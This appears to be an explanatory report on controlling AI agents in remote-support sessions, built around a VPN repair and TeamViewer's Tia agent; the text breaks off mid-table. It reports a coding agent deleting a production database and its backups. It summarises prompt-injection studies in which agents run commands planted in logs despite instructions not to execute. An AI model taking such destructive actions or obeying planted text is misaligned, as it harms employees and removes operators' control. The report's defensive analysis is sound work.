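# Limiting and recording what AI agents do inside privileged remote-access sessions

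## Remote sessions, and what changes when an AI agent acts in them

Remote access software lets a person at one computer see and operate another over a network. Companies use it to repair employees' laptops, run servers in distant data centres and keep tills and industrial machines working without sending anyone to the site. Many of these connections are privileged sessions, in which the person connecting has an administrator's rights to change settings, software or data. Since 2025 vendors have put AI agents into such sessions. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Companies already had to decide how far to trust a technician. Now they also have to decide what an agent may read and change on the machine, for how long and with whose approval. They also need a way to tell afterwards whether the technician or the agent took each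 action.

### How a session works

The endpoint is the device being accessed remotely, and the endpoint client is the remote-access program installed on it. Vendors often call this program an "agent" too, but the term has nothing to do with AI. The technician opens the session and is responsible for it. Company firewalls usually refuse connections from outside, so both machines connect out to the vendor's servers, which link them. The German vendor TeamViewer states in its *Fundamental security overview* that after this handshake about 70% of its sessions run directly between the two machines, while its relay servers carry the rest. TeamViewer also says that the private keys never leave the two computers, so the relay cannot read the traffic. Such encryption is meant to prevent eavesdropping and does not limit what the technician does on the endpoint.

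The account under which the technician's commands run sets the limit, and products differ greatly in what that account allows. Quick Assist, a support tool for Windows, gives the technician relatively limited rights. According to Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users*, the technician obtains a time-limited code and gives it by phone or message to the device user (the person who normally works at the machine), who types it in and allows screen sharing. The technician needs a second permission to take control of the screen, and then has broadly the same rights as the device user, who may still have to answer Windows' own permission prompts.

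Automox, which sells device-management software with built-in remote tools from Splashtop, gives technicians much more access. On Windows, its endpoint client runs as a service under SYSTEM, the operating system's own account, and starts before anyone signs in. A technician's command shell also runs as SYSTEM, or as root, the equivalent on a Mac. The shell doesn't need the device user's consent, because the consent prompt (the request on the endpoint to allow a session or one of its functions) covers only screen control. The shell also works on servers and kiosks with nobody logged in. A session to a device where nobody is present to consent is called unattended access. For Remote Help, Microsoft's managed alternative to Quick Assist, MSEndpointMgr's practitioners' guide *Intune Remote Help* (2026) recommends keeping consent-based sessions for employees' Windows machines and using unattended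 access for kiosks and other devices without a user.

Administrators often reach servers through an access broker, a service between the actor and the endpoint that checks policy, supplies the credential and opens the session. Session Manager, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is one such broker, and servers reached through it need no open inbound port. According to AWS's *Turn on or turn off ssm-user account administrative permissions*, the endpoint client creates a local account for these sessions and gives it full administrative rights, through membership of the Administrators group on Windows or an entry in the equivalent list on Linux and macOS. AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* recommends limiting who may start a session and on which servers. Unless the customer removes the account's administrative rights, anyone allowed to start a session on a server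 has full administrative control of it.

Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the rights its current task needs. The AWS default account breaks this rule in a common way, because its administrator rights stay in force whether or not anybody is using them. Such rights are called standing privilege. The alternative, just-in-time access, grants rights on request for one task and withdraws them when the task ends or time runs out. A time limit on sessions is a weaker control. Trend Micro, a security vendor, allows only two staff roles to use its remote investigation shell and ends sessions after two hours, or after ten idle minutes, but someone in either role can open another session a minute later without stating a task.

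Records of these sessions take two forms. A session recording is a video or keystroke capture that people can replay. An audit record is a structured log entry of who did what, to what, when and on whose authority. Automox's audit trail records who opened a command shell, the device, the time and the type of shell, but not the commands typed. AWS Session Manager cannot log a session when it only tunnels an SSH connection, because it cannot read the encrypted traffic. If one human is in the session, an investigator can at least guess who typed, but that guess is no longer reliable once an AI agent is in the same session. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments.

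### A failing VPN client

In an ordinary repair, a technician might open a remote session to an employee's laptop because its VPN client, the program that connects the laptop to the company network through an encrypted tunnel, has stopped working. The technician then has five possible actions.

| Action | Reads or changes | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network settings | Reads | Nothing to undo |
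| Read the event log | Reads | Nothing to undo on the laptop, but the contents have left it |
| Restart the VPN service | Changes | Easy: the service normally comes back within seconds |
| Delete the stored profile | Changes | Hard, unless someone saved a copy |
| Reinstall the client | Changes | Hard: it replaces program files and may discard settings |

The profile holds the server address and the sign-in settings. Deleting it may well fix the fault, but if it doesn't, the employee is worse off than before the call. A restart takes a few seconds. A relay session over the ordinary internet should survive it, but one running through the VPN would drop.

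The event log row is hard to classify. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that repair networks, separates low-risk reads from sensitive ones and treats fetching logs as routine diagnosis. On an employee's laptop, however, an event log may contain user names, internal addresses and traces of what the person was doing that day. It may also contain text that an outsider wrote, which matters more for an AI agent.

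### What an AI agent changes

A technician watching an AI agent work may be too slow to stop it. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups as well. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. This was not a support session, and the account is the founder's own, but nine seconds is hardly enough time to read a command, see what is wrong with it and disconnect. For the hard-to-undo actions in the table, any useful control therefore has to take effect before the action runs. One such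 control is approval, which is a person's permission for one specific action, given in advance.

An AI agent also chooses its steps as it works. An administrator can read a repair script line by line before running it, and Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account as running a stable program against predefined resources. An agent with the goal "get the VPN working" may restart the service, or it may conclude that the firewall is at fault and start changing rules that nobody had considered part of the job.

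The actions an agent can choose from depend on its tools. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions and outputs a structured call. The host program executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, which shapes the next call. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They also note that an agent can do more whenever someone connects another tool, without any change to the agent's own code.

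That feedback of text makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. This can happen because the operator's instructions, the technician's request and the contents of a log all reach the model as text, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the model has no built-in mechanism for keeping them apart. Getting text into a log is not hard, because an application that fails on some input often copies that input into its error message. The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of models that read security logs, has no credentials or inside access and can only send traffic to a public service. A laptop's event log also records outside text, such as the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks the laptop has tried to join.

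How often agents follow planted instructions varies widely by model. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands and cloud logs containing planted instructions. His test program intercepted every command, so none ran. When the prompt let the models both investigate and fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When told to report findings and execute nothing, seven of the eight issued it in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did in 30%. Shah worked alone and wrote the attack texts himself, and several of the models were already old in April 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current product would behave.

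His control runs may be more useful for the VPN case. With ordinary logs and no attacker, Llama still issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Some of these logs were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps taken. An agent that reads an old event log note about someone deleting the VPN profile might delete it again.

Shayoni and colleagues tested safeguards against malicious text in tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages by running three small open models through 80 attack scenarios each. When the models' actions were executed without any check, 82.5% of the 240 runs ended in an unsafe action. A safety warning in the prompt cut this to 25.6%. Blocking the configuration-change tool cut it to 5%, but also stopped every change the operator had approved. A policy gate outside the model, which compared each high-impact call with a trusted approval record,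 allowed no unsafe actions in the 240 runs and kept the approved changes working. The test assumed that the attacker could not alter the approval record, so this result holds only as long as the company's change records are sound.

An agent that works from the screen, as a human technician does, faces the same problem through the images it reads. *MIRAGE* (2026) found all five agents it tested vulnerable to text planted in user-written content on phone screens, though it did not cover desktops and tested only single steps. On web pages, tests against older attacks can overstate how well defences work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that four defences cut the rate at which an agent clicked an older benchmark's obvious pop-ups from 71.8% to between 0% and 7.3%. On the study's own attack pages, the agents still carried out the attacker's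 task at average rates above 90%.

Percentages of this kind also depend on who counts as a victim. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-scored the same runs in two ways. Counting every use of the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%; checking whether the agent had used it with the attacker's arguments gave 1.2%. An agent that restarts the VPN service after reading a poisoned log may only have been doing its job. (Shah's word-for-word count does not have this problem.)

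### Five levels at which to limit the agent

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as an attack that uses the agent's access rights. The planted text has none, so the damage depends on the rights the agent holds when it reads the text. Drawing on earlier work, they list five levels at which a company can narrow those rights. They concede that the field has no agreed way to measure whether such limits succeed.

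The coarsest limit is on the tool inventory, the set of tools the agent can see. For the VPN repair, this could be five narrow tools, one for each row of the table, and no command shell. Adding a shell would make the other limits mostly ineffective, because that one tool could perform all five actions and everything else SYSTEM can do. Products built for human technicians often can't separate permissions this finely. In Automox's remote tools, a single permission covers Windows services, the registry editor, the device manager and the task manager, so anyone allowed to restart the VPN service can also edit the registry.

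At the invocation level, access depends on whether the current step needs the tool. An agent that has read only the network settings may have no reason yet to use the deletion tool, even if it is in the inventory. A rule might block the tool until a restart has failed. Surapani and colleagues propose a stricter rule for agents that have just read untrusted content, under which any later change needs fresh authorization, even with a tool the agent already has. In the VPN repair, an agent that had read the event log could not restart the service until a policy check or a person authorized it. This is safe but inconvenient, because reading the log and then restarting the service is a very common sequence.

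Arguments are the details inside a call. Permission to restart a service is harmless if the only service name allowed is the VPN's, but dangerous if the agent can enter the name of the antivirus program. For the event log, the arguments would specify the source and period, such as VPN entries from the past day. For deletion, they would specify one named profile on this laptop. Reinstallation needs a fixed package from the company's own software store, because an agent that can supply a download address can install anything.

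Data limits control how much of a tool's output reaches the model. Software on the endpoint could remove user names, addresses and session tokens from the log before the agent sees it, which would protect the employee with little effect on the diagnosis. This helps less against prompt injection, because the planted text may be in the VPN entries the agent needs. Filters that look for such text have done badly on logs. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both recognized the same texts outside a log.

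An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, called a sub-agent. A sub-agent that reads a long event log needs access only to that log. If it inherited the whole session's access, the agent most exposed to planted text could also delete the profile. Limiting the sub-agent to reading and reporting back makes an attack through planted text harder, though a poisoned summary can still mislead the agent that receives it.

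None of the five levels covers sequences of actions. Reading the log and sending a message to the helpdesk are each fine alone, but together they can send the employee's data outside the company. The levels also don't set an end time for access. Surapani and colleagues address this separately, noting that a credential may remain valid after its task is complete. Once the VPN connects, the agent no longer needs the right to delete the profile, even if the technician keeps the session open for another hour to look at the printer.

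## What consent to a remote session covers

The company sets all of these limits, and the person using the laptop usually has no say in them. That person's own control is the consent prompt. In the VPN repair, a box appears on the employee's screen, and the technician gets in when the employee clicks "Allow". Vendors' documentation describes fairly exactly what that click permits.

### What the device user agrees to

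A company that uses TeamViewer decides how much the device user gets to confirm. TeamViewer's *Policy rules* lists five settings for incoming connections. "Full access" lets the technician use every function straight away. "Confirm all" allows the same functions once the device user confirms. "View and show" lets the technician see the screen and point at things with a cursor, but not change anything. A fourth setting refuses every connection without showing a prompt, and the fifth allows custom rules for each function.

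Into Windows, a tutorial site, shows eight of these functions in an older version of the client, including viewing the screen, controlling the computer, transferring files and locking the local keyboard and mouse. The person configuring the client can allow each one, deny it or require confirmation. A cautious device user could therefore let a technician view the screen but refuse file transfers. But "Control this computer" is a single function that covers both moving a window and deleting the VPN profile. Administrators can also enforce the settings, which greys them out on the endpoint, so employees see only the confirmation prompts their employer has left enabled.

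Microsoft's Remote Help offers fewer choices and shows the device user more about who is asking. The technician and the device user both sign in with work accounts. According to Microsoft's *Evaluate privacy, permission, and compliance considerations*, the device user sees the technician's name, company, verified domain and job title, then allows screen sharing, allows full control, or declines. MSEndpointMgr describes view-only as the recommended default because it intrudes least on privacy.

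A third mode, elevation, lets the technician respond when Windows asks for administrator permission. Even when the device user's click opens the session, the technician needs a separate permission for elevation, which the company assigns through its staff roles.

Industrial products use similar prompts. Rockwell Automation's *Approve remote access* describes a window on the machine that shows the username and IP address of whoever is connecting. The operator can refuse the connection, or end it later from a list of connected users.

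### A prompt that attackers could get past

In February 2026 TeamViewer (2026) disclosed a flaw that let someone already authenticated for a session bypass the "Allow after confirmation" setting and gain access before the device user had confirmed. The flaw, CVE-2026-23572, affected the Full and Host clients on Windows, macOS and Linux in versions before 15.74.5, and TeamViewer rated its severity 7.2 out of 10. An attacker first needed either the machine's ID and password, a session link, or Easy Access (TeamViewer's password-free sign-in for trusted accounts). TeamViewer said it had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-23572 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, repeats TeamViewer's wording and adds no independent test.

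TeamViewer told customers who couldn't update at once to set "Control this computer" to "Allow after confirmation", and stated explicitly in its bulletin that this prevents exploitation. Techzine's *Security vulnerability in TeamViewer bypassed permission checks* pointed out that this looks like the kind of control the flaw defeated. Perhaps the flaw bypassed only the confirmations for additional functions and not the one for control itself, but the bulletin has no technical account that would confirm this.

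The flaw matters here because the endpoint client both shows the consent prompt and carries out the technician's commands. Its own code has to block each function until the user answers. If that code has a mistake, the client may already have all the rights it needs to act without consent. Nothing would prompt the operating system to intervene, because the client is a trusted program that appears to be working normally.

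A human technician who sees that the other side hasn't confirmed will normally wait, but an AI agent that sends tool calls as soon as a connection opens relies on the client to hold them back. A company using such an agent would therefore want a second check outside the client, such as an access broker that blocks the calls or an operating-system account without the necessary rights.

A prompt from another layer can also cause trouble. IBM's *Unattended access stops working with TeamViewer Add-on after upgrading to Android 15* describes devices that began to show a prompt for sessions meant to run with nobody present. IBM traced the problem to a missing entry in Samsung's device-management settings, and the prompt went away once the administrator entered the identifier of TeamViewer's app there. The prompt seems to have come from the operating system, outside the control of TeamViewer's own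 settings, as an independent check should. On an unattended device, though, it only blocked the repair until an administrator approved the app permanently.

### What a working prompt leaves open

If the prompt works and the device user reads it, they see a name and job title in Remote Help, or a username and network address in Rockwell's product. Both identify the connecting account. If the technician then starts an AI agent, the name on the prompt is still correct, but the device user can't tell from it that a language model now chooses some of the commands.

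An agent can also gain abilities after the company has installed the product. TeamViewer's data sheet of March 2026 described Tia, its AI assistant for support sessions, as strictly read-only and unable to run code. By August, *Use Tia to troubleshoot IT issues* described a mode in which Tia can change the device if the company's administrator has enabled the mode and the technician approves. TeamViewer's instructions for Tia don't mention asking the device user anything new. An employee who clicked "Allow" in March for a read-only assistant could have clicked "Allow" again in August for one that could run repairs.

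Products can require consent for individual actions. By default, the older TeamViewer (Classic) required the device user to accept each script before the client downloaded and started it, though administrators could switch the request off for unattended machines. Accepting each script comes much closer to approval than a general "Allow" does, although few employees could judge a PowerShell script if they saw one. For a VPN repair, a request to "delete the saved VPN profile" would be more useful to them than the code.

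Consent to a session also doesn't determine which data goes to a model. When a session starts, Tia automatically receives a snapshot of the device. According to TeamViewer, this may include the serial number, installed software, running services, local IP address and whether the firewall is on, but no documents, messages or keystrokes. The technician can add a screenshot, which could include an email the employee has left open. TeamViewer says its AI features use models from Azure OpenAI and Google Gemini. It describes administrator controls over all this, but doesn't describe asking the device user for separate consent to the snapshot.

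TeamViewer does ask separately about another AI feature, Session Insights, which writes summaries of support sessions. It captures clicks, keyboard entries and terminal activity, which TeamViewer says it first anonymizes on the device. TeamViewer's *Generate and use session summaries* describes a pop-up at the start of outgoing support sessions where, by default, the device user has to allow the summary. The device user can also stop a running summary and discard it, according to *AI features now enabled by default and new in‑session controls*, TeamViewer's April 2026 notice that it was turning on AI features, including Tia, for its customers by default.

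TeamViewer's *Generate session summaries with Session Insights* states that when a company sets up summaries for incoming connections to devices it manages, the remote side has no option to refuse, because the company manages all the devices concerned. This is the case that matters most for an employee's laptop. An employer may have good reasons to document repairs to its own equipment, but whether the feature needs the device user's consent depends on which side of the connection the company configures.

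In November 2024 a TeamViewer executive told Business Insider that the software notifies users when AI processes a session. Session Insights does show such a pop-up, but TeamViewer's instructions for Tia don't describe one. Asking for consent to AI separately from consent to the session is practical, because meeting software already does it. Webex's *Explicit consent in meetings* lists the AI assistant, along with recordings and transcripts, among the features that need every participant's agreement. A participant who declines goes into a restricted mode.

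Nobody can answer a consent prompt on an unattended device. TeamViewer has a policy that gives the technician full access whenever the device is at the Windows login screen. Devicie's vendor guide, *Microsoft Intune Remote Help*, describes a permission to connect to enrolled Android devices without user acceptance. The practice is much older than AI agents. Microsoft's *How to shadow a Terminal Server session without a prompt for approval* explains how to give administrators full control of other people's sessions without their permission. Since nobody will be at a kiosk or server to object, the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do there.

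### Work that never appears on the screen

Consent lasts only as long as the device user can withdraw it, and they can't sensibly do that unless they notice something going wrong. Many support tools work in the background. *Remote Background Management*, a manual from around 2019, covers a product whose advanced edition offers command shells, file transfer and control of processes, services and the registry. The companion page *Remote Command Line* explains that the tool runs under a service, so programs started through it don't appear on screen. If a technician starts Notepad this way, the device user sees no window.

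All the actions in the VPN repair could happen this way. The employee might notice a dropped connection when the service restarts, but reading the event log leaves nothing to notice, and the employee may discover a deleted profile only at the next sign-in. An AI agent that works through command tools doesn't need to move the mouse or open a settings window, so an employee watching it learns less than they would from watching a technician click through menus to do the same thing.

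TeamViewer also offers a remote terminal, which gives access to the Windows command prompt without a remote-control session, according to its *Access the command prompt via Remote terminal connection*. A reply in the forum thread *Remote command line* recommends the terminal to a customer who wants to run commands without interrupting the person at the machine.

In the forum thread *Unattended remote terminal*, TeamViewer customers complain that the remote terminal always asks the device user to confirm, even on machines they can already control without asking. One writes that the confirmation "kills utility". A customer in *How to establish a remote terminal on Windows PC silenty* wants to remove the taskbar notice, which a competing product doesn't show. These are only a handful of posts, and TeamViewer may have changed the behaviour since, but they suggest that administrators see the prompt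 as an obstacle and that vendors have a commercial reason to make it optional. Even with the prompt, the employee learns only that someone has opened a terminal, not what that person types into it.

Screen sessions can hide work too. TeamViewer has an optional orange frame that shows device users when someone is viewing their screen, but it also has a black-screen setting. This covers the screen with a security image and disables the local controls, which the device user can restore by pressing Ctrl-Alt-Del. A technician might want this on an unattended shop till, where customers could otherwise read or touch the screen. But an employee sitting at a laptop would know only that a session is in progress.

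### Controls made for human technicians

Besides relying on the device user, companies commonly restrict powerful tools to certain staff roles. According to Veeam's *Accessing Remote PowerShell Console*, only three named administrator and operator roles can use its remote shell, and the service provider must first enable shell access to the machines. Once inside, the technician can do everything that a local console allows. The role check only controls who can open the shell, so it would not limit an agent working through one that a technician had already opened.

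WatchGuard's *Configure Remote Control Settings* describes a more useful way to divide access for agents. An administrator can turn the terminal, process monitor, service monitor and file transfer on or off separately, then assign those settings to computers. For the VPN repair, the administrator could leave the service monitor on and the terminal off, but would still need to limit which services the agent may restart.

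Default settings affect how well role checks work. In the *Remote Background Management* manual, access depends on the technician's role, but the feature was enabled by default for new accounts. Microsoft, by contrast, advises Remote Help customers to grant elevation only to the roles that need it and to disable unattended access for normal support.

A few products try to keep the device user informed about tools that don't show on the screen. VMware's documentation for a 2020 release of Workspace ONE Assist describes a four-digit PIN that the technician gives the device user, who enters it to grant access. The software drew a blue outline around the device's screen whenever the technician used a tool, including the file manager and the remote shell. The outline made background work noticeable, but it looked the same whether the technician was reading a file or deleting one. Unattended mode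 showed no privacy notice. The current product may behave differently.

A log that the device user could read afterwards would help more, but the records commonly kept contain little detail. TeamViewer can write incoming connections to a text file on the endpoint, and administrators can hide the client's menu item for opening log files. Remote Help keeps the start and end times, the two people, the device and the features used, for up to 30 days. It stores no screen images, recordings or keystrokes. This protects the employee's privacy, but an employee who finds the VPN profile missing the next morning could, at best, establish that a technician had full control on Tuesday afternoon.

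### Why consent is still worth having

Consent protects the employee against the person on the other end, whatever tools that person uses. Karolinska Institutet's *TeamViewer Quicksupport* page tells staff at the Swedish medical university that the helpdesk cannot connect without their approval. This rule is easy to remember, and it gives employees grounds for suspicion when a stranger turns up on their screen. A verified name and job title help them spot an impostor. They can also close a medical record or a private message before they click "Allow", which may be the prompt's most valuable privacy benefit.

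The device user may also know things that neither the technician nor the agent can see. A machine operator knows whether a colleague has a hand near the moving parts, and an office worker knows that a restart should wait ten minutes because the VPN is carrying a customer call. The user's right to refuse or end a session is therefore worth keeping, even when the company owns the device.

Ending a session is a limited safety measure. It doesn't restore a deleted profile, and a script already running on the endpoint may continue after the connection closes.

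### What one "Allow" authorizes in the VPN repair

What the technician can do once the employee consents depends partly on the product. With view-only access, the technician can read the network settings if the employee opens them, but can't change anything. Full control normally gives the technician the employee's own rights, which are enough to read the network settings and much of the event log. Restarting a service or reinstalling the client usually requires administrator rights, and deleting the profile may too, depending on where the VPN client stores it. If the technician's role includes elevation, or the endpoint client runs commands as SYSTEM, one click by the employee can allow all five actions.

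The employee's consent is much narrower. Someone who asks the helpdesk to fix a broken connection and allows it to look at the laptop can reasonably expect it to read the network settings. Reading the event log is harder to justify. The employee can watch a technician scroll through the log on the screen and object, but has no chance to consider how the data is used when an AI agent fetches the log in the background and sends it to a model provider. Clicking "Allow" shouldn't count as consent to that use.

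The prompt did not mention restarting the service, deleting the profile or reinstalling the client. The authority to make those changes comes from the employer, through the technician's role and any company rules. Choosing "Allow" therefore does not approve any of them, even where it makes all three technically possible. Someone has to approve each change separately, or the company has to approve it beforehand in a policy. When Tia proposes a change, TeamViewer leaves the approval to the technician, so the protection depends on how carefully the technician reads the proposal.

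## TeamViewer's Tia: an AI agent inside the support session

Tia, short for TeamViewer Intelligent Agent, is a chat panel in the technician's session window. The technician describes a fault in English, the only language Tia's troubleshooting supports so far. Tia replies with advice or, if the company allows it, runs scripts on the endpoint. TeamViewer (2026) announced on 8 September that the version that can make changes was generally available. According to the launch release, Tia can investigate a fault, identify its cause, apply a fix once the technician approves it, and check that the problem is gone. Almost everything publicly known about how it does this comes from TeamViewer.

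### Three modes

Tia starts in Advise mode, where it answers questions and suggests steps but can't run anything on the device. Diagnose mode adds scripts that collect current data from the device. Resolve mode adds scripts that change the device, and these need approval before they run.

Diagnose and Resolve require an extra program on the endpoint, the Automation Client. According to TeamViewer's security FAQ, Tia chooses or writes a script, the Automation Client runs it locally, and the endpoint's response goes back to Tia. This cycle can repeat several times during a repair, so what a script finds on the endpoint can influence which script Tia proposes next.

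Technicians choose from the modes their company has assigned to them and can switch during the session. According to TeamViewer, Tia may also recommend a switch. A technician with access to all three modes could sensibly keep Tia in Diagnose until the cause is clear. But if Tia has just read a log containing text planted by an attacker, that text may have caused it to recommend Resolve, and the technician would see only a plausible suggestion in the chat.

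### What Tia reads

Tia receives its snapshot of the device before the technician asks it anything. The March data sheet (TeamViewer, 2026) has the fullest list of what the snapshot may contain.

| Part of the snapshot | Fields it may include |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Model, manufacturer, serial number, processor, memory, storage capacity and health, graphics, monitors, network adapters, BIOS version and date |
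| Operating system | Name, version, build, installation and start-up details, language, time zone, uptime |
| Software and drivers | Names, versions, publishers, install dates, data about application crashes and hangs |
| Services | Name, type, and state (for example, running or stopped) |
| Network and security | Adapter type and model, local IP address and subnet, whether the firewall is on |
| Battery | Charge level |

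TeamViewer defends this list by pointing out that a technician could see the same information in an ordinary session. But a technician looking into a VPN fault would normally check only a few of these items, while Tia can receive the whole list each time. A list of installed applications can also reveal something personal, for instance if it includes a screen reader.

Tia receives a screenshot only when the technician clicks TeamViewer's screenshot icon in the chat. It can also draw on summaries of earlier support sessions, which TeamViewer's *Tia troubleshooting Capabilities* (2026) describes as validated records of problems and solutions. If ten colleagues had the same VPN fault last week, Tia may find the fix that worked for them. Tia can use only the summaries that the technician has permission to view, so an administrator who gives a technician wide access to old summaries gives Tia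 the same access. A summary of a session on a compromised laptop could also, in principle, carry a planted instruction into the repair of another machine.

In Diagnose and Resolve, Tia also reads whatever its scripts return, such as an event log. TeamViewer's assurance that the snapshot leaves out personal content doesn't cover this output. TeamViewer describes in detail how software on the device replaces email addresses, card numbers and similar data with placeholders, but that description is for Session Insights. For Tia's troubleshooting, it uses the term "controlled inputs", meaning that the mode, the technician's permissions and the type of device determine what Tia gets. A company that wants names removed from a log before Tia reads it would need to ask TeamViewer whether that happens.

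### Who writes the script

TeamViewer's approval rules depend on whether a script changes the device and on who wrote it.

| | TeamViewer wrote it | Tia generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Runs without approval | The technician sees it for review before it runs |
| Changes the device | Runs after the technician approves | Off until an administrator enables it, then runs after the technician approves |

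TeamViewer's own scripts come from its Tool Catalog, which sorts them into networking, security, software, storage, system, processes and configuration. The categories help Tia find a suitable script and show technicians where Tia can help. TeamViewer doesn't describe them as permissions, so administrators apparently can't allow networking scripts while forbidding those that deal with files.

By default, Tia makes changes using scripts that TeamViewer has reviewed and digitally signed. The signature lets software on the endpoint check that a script came from TeamViewer and that nobody has altered it since. Restricting Tia to a fixed set of scripts is a good defence against a model inventing a destructive command, but Tia can still choose the wrong script. The risk also depends on the arguments a script accepts, such as which service names can be passed to a reviewed restart script. TeamViewer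 doesn't explain how it limits these arguments or whether the technician sees them before approving.

When the catalogue has nothing suitable, Tia can write its own diagnostic script. TeamViewer says this code "must not make changes to the remote device", but it doesn't say what would stop a script that did. TeamViewer could run the script under an account that can't change the device's files and settings, or reject any script that uses commands outside a permitted list, but it describes neither method. It does list "constrained tool access" among its measures against model errors, which might include something of this kind. The technician's review is the only specific check on generated code in the published material.

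That review is harder than it sounds because a script can combine PowerShell commands beginning with "Get", which normally only read data, with calls to other programs. A script that exports an event log also writes a file, even though its purpose is diagnosis. Telling the model not to change anything is not a reliable safeguard, since one model in Shah's log tests often ignored such an instruction.

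The risk is greatest for companies that leave generated system-changing scripts off, because their administrators may assume that only TeamViewer's reviewed code can alter a laptop. But Diagnose mode still lets Tia generate code, and TeamViewer mentions no separate switch for it. If Tia wrongly treats a script as read-only and the technician misses the mistake, the script could change the laptop in a mode the company believed was read-only.

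### What administrators can limit

Tia can change a laptop only if several conditions are met, including having the right licence. TeamViewer limits Diagnose and Resolve to its Premium, Corporate, Tensor and TeamViewer ONE licences, and customers on the smaller Business licence get only Advise, according to its guide for administrators (TeamViewer, 2026).

The administrator then assigns each technician or group of technicians one of three packages. Contextual assistance is the default and provides Advise. Live diagnostics adds Diagnose, and End-to-end resolution adds Resolve. A helpdesk could give new staff the default package and reserve End-to-end resolution for people who already make such changes by hand.

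The device must also be managed, meaning the company has registered it and TeamViewer's client is already installed. A technician therefore can't have Tia run scripts on a customer's privately owned computer. The device also needs the Automation Client, which connects only to the TeamViewer client on the same machine. Administrators can deploy the Automation Client to all managed devices or try it first in a "Test Box" of up to 100 devices.

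Leaving the Automation Client off a machine looks like the strongest of these limits, because Tia then has no program there to run its scripts. A company that has deployed the client everywhere has to rely on settings instead. TeamViewer suggests a policy called Block Tia Modes for sensitive machines, including executives' devices, production servers, factory-floor machines, industrial control systems and devices subject to regulation. This makes sense for a server or a production line, where even a routine service restart can interrupt many people's work.

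Administrators should check whether a local user can change the Block Tia Modes setting on the device. TeamViewer's *Policy settings* explains that local users can later change settings applied by device policies unless the administrator also enforces them. TeamViewer doesn't say whether Block Tia Modes needs this extra step. The policy also restricts only Tia, so a technician with full control of a blocked server can still open a command prompt and paste in a script that a language model wrote elsewhere.

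These controls let a company choose which people and devices get which modes, but they don't limit access to the current task. A technician who receives End-to-end resolution keeps it until an administrator removes it, so it is a standing privilege. TeamViewer says the controls let customers introduce its AI "in a least-privilege way", but it describes no option to grant Resolve for a single ticket, end it after an hour or confine it to the VPN service.

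### The VPN repair in each mode

For the employee's broken VPN connection, the three modes would allow roughly the following.

| Action | Advise | Diagnose | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the network settings | Partly, from the snapshot | Yes, with a script | Yes, with a script |
| Read the event log | Only what a screenshot shows | Yes, with a script | Yes, with a script |
| Restart the VPN service | Suggests it | Suggests it | Does it after approval |
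| Delete the stored profile | Suggests it | Suggests it | Does it after approval, if it has a script |
| Reinstall the client | Suggests it | Suggests it | Does it after approval, if it has a script |

Advise may be enough for a simple fault. The snapshot shows the state of each service, so Tia could detect that the VPN service has stopped and tell the technician to start it. But the snapshot dates from the start of the session, so if the technician restarts the service and the connection still fails, Tia won't have that information unless the technician describes what happened or adds a screenshot. The stored profile isn't in the snapshot either, so a wrong server address would be hard for Tia to find.

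Diagnose removes most of these difficulties. A catalogue script could read the current network settings without interrupting anyone, which seems reasonable. The event log is a harder case because TeamViewer's rule depends on whether a script changes the device, not on how private the data is. Tia can therefore fetch the log without asking if the catalogue has a script for it, but if Tia has to write the script itself, the technician sees it first. Whether a person checks before the log entries reach the model may therefore depend on whether TeamViewer has already written a script for them.

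Restarting a service is a common repair, so TeamViewer probably has a script for it, and in Resolve the technician would only have to approve it. A script for deleting the profile is less certain because VPN clients store their profiles in different places. Tia may need to generate one, but by default it can't generate scripts that make changes. In that case, it would have to leave the deletion to the technician. This default is useful here because deletions are hard to undo. Reinstalling the client would raise the same problem if the catalogue has no script for the company's VPN.

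If the administrator has enabled generated changes, the technician has to judge a new script while the employee waits. A script that deletes one named file is easy to check, but one that searches for profiles and deletes every match may look almost the same and could remove the settings for a second, working VPN. TeamViewer recommends reviewing such scripts carefully but doesn't mention an automatic backup, so a cautious technician would copy the profile first.

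### Whose approval counts

TeamViewer's security FAQ says that any system-changing script needs "explicit user approval". The launch release makes clear that "user" means the technician, whom it calls the IT expert, though an employee might take it to mean the person at the laptop. TeamViewer describes no control in Tia that requires the technician to ask the employee before restarting anything.

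The launch release also promotes Tia as a way for less experienced technicians to resolve more cases. These technicians are the least able to tell when a proposed fix is wrong. If a company uses Tia to let them handle faults they couldn't diagnose themselves, it should expect their approval to be a weaker check than a senior colleague's. Experiments described later in this report bear on how reliably people catch bad actions when asked to approve them.

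TeamViewer cites its own survey to support Tia's review-and-approve model. Sapio Research, a market research firm, questioned 4,200 managers and employees for TeamViewer in April and May 2026. According to the launch release, 39% were open to AI acting at all, and most of those preferred the review-and-approve model. TeamViewer's full survey report, *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace*, breaks down the figures.

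| Preferred role for AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Acts in the background before a problem affects me | 4% |
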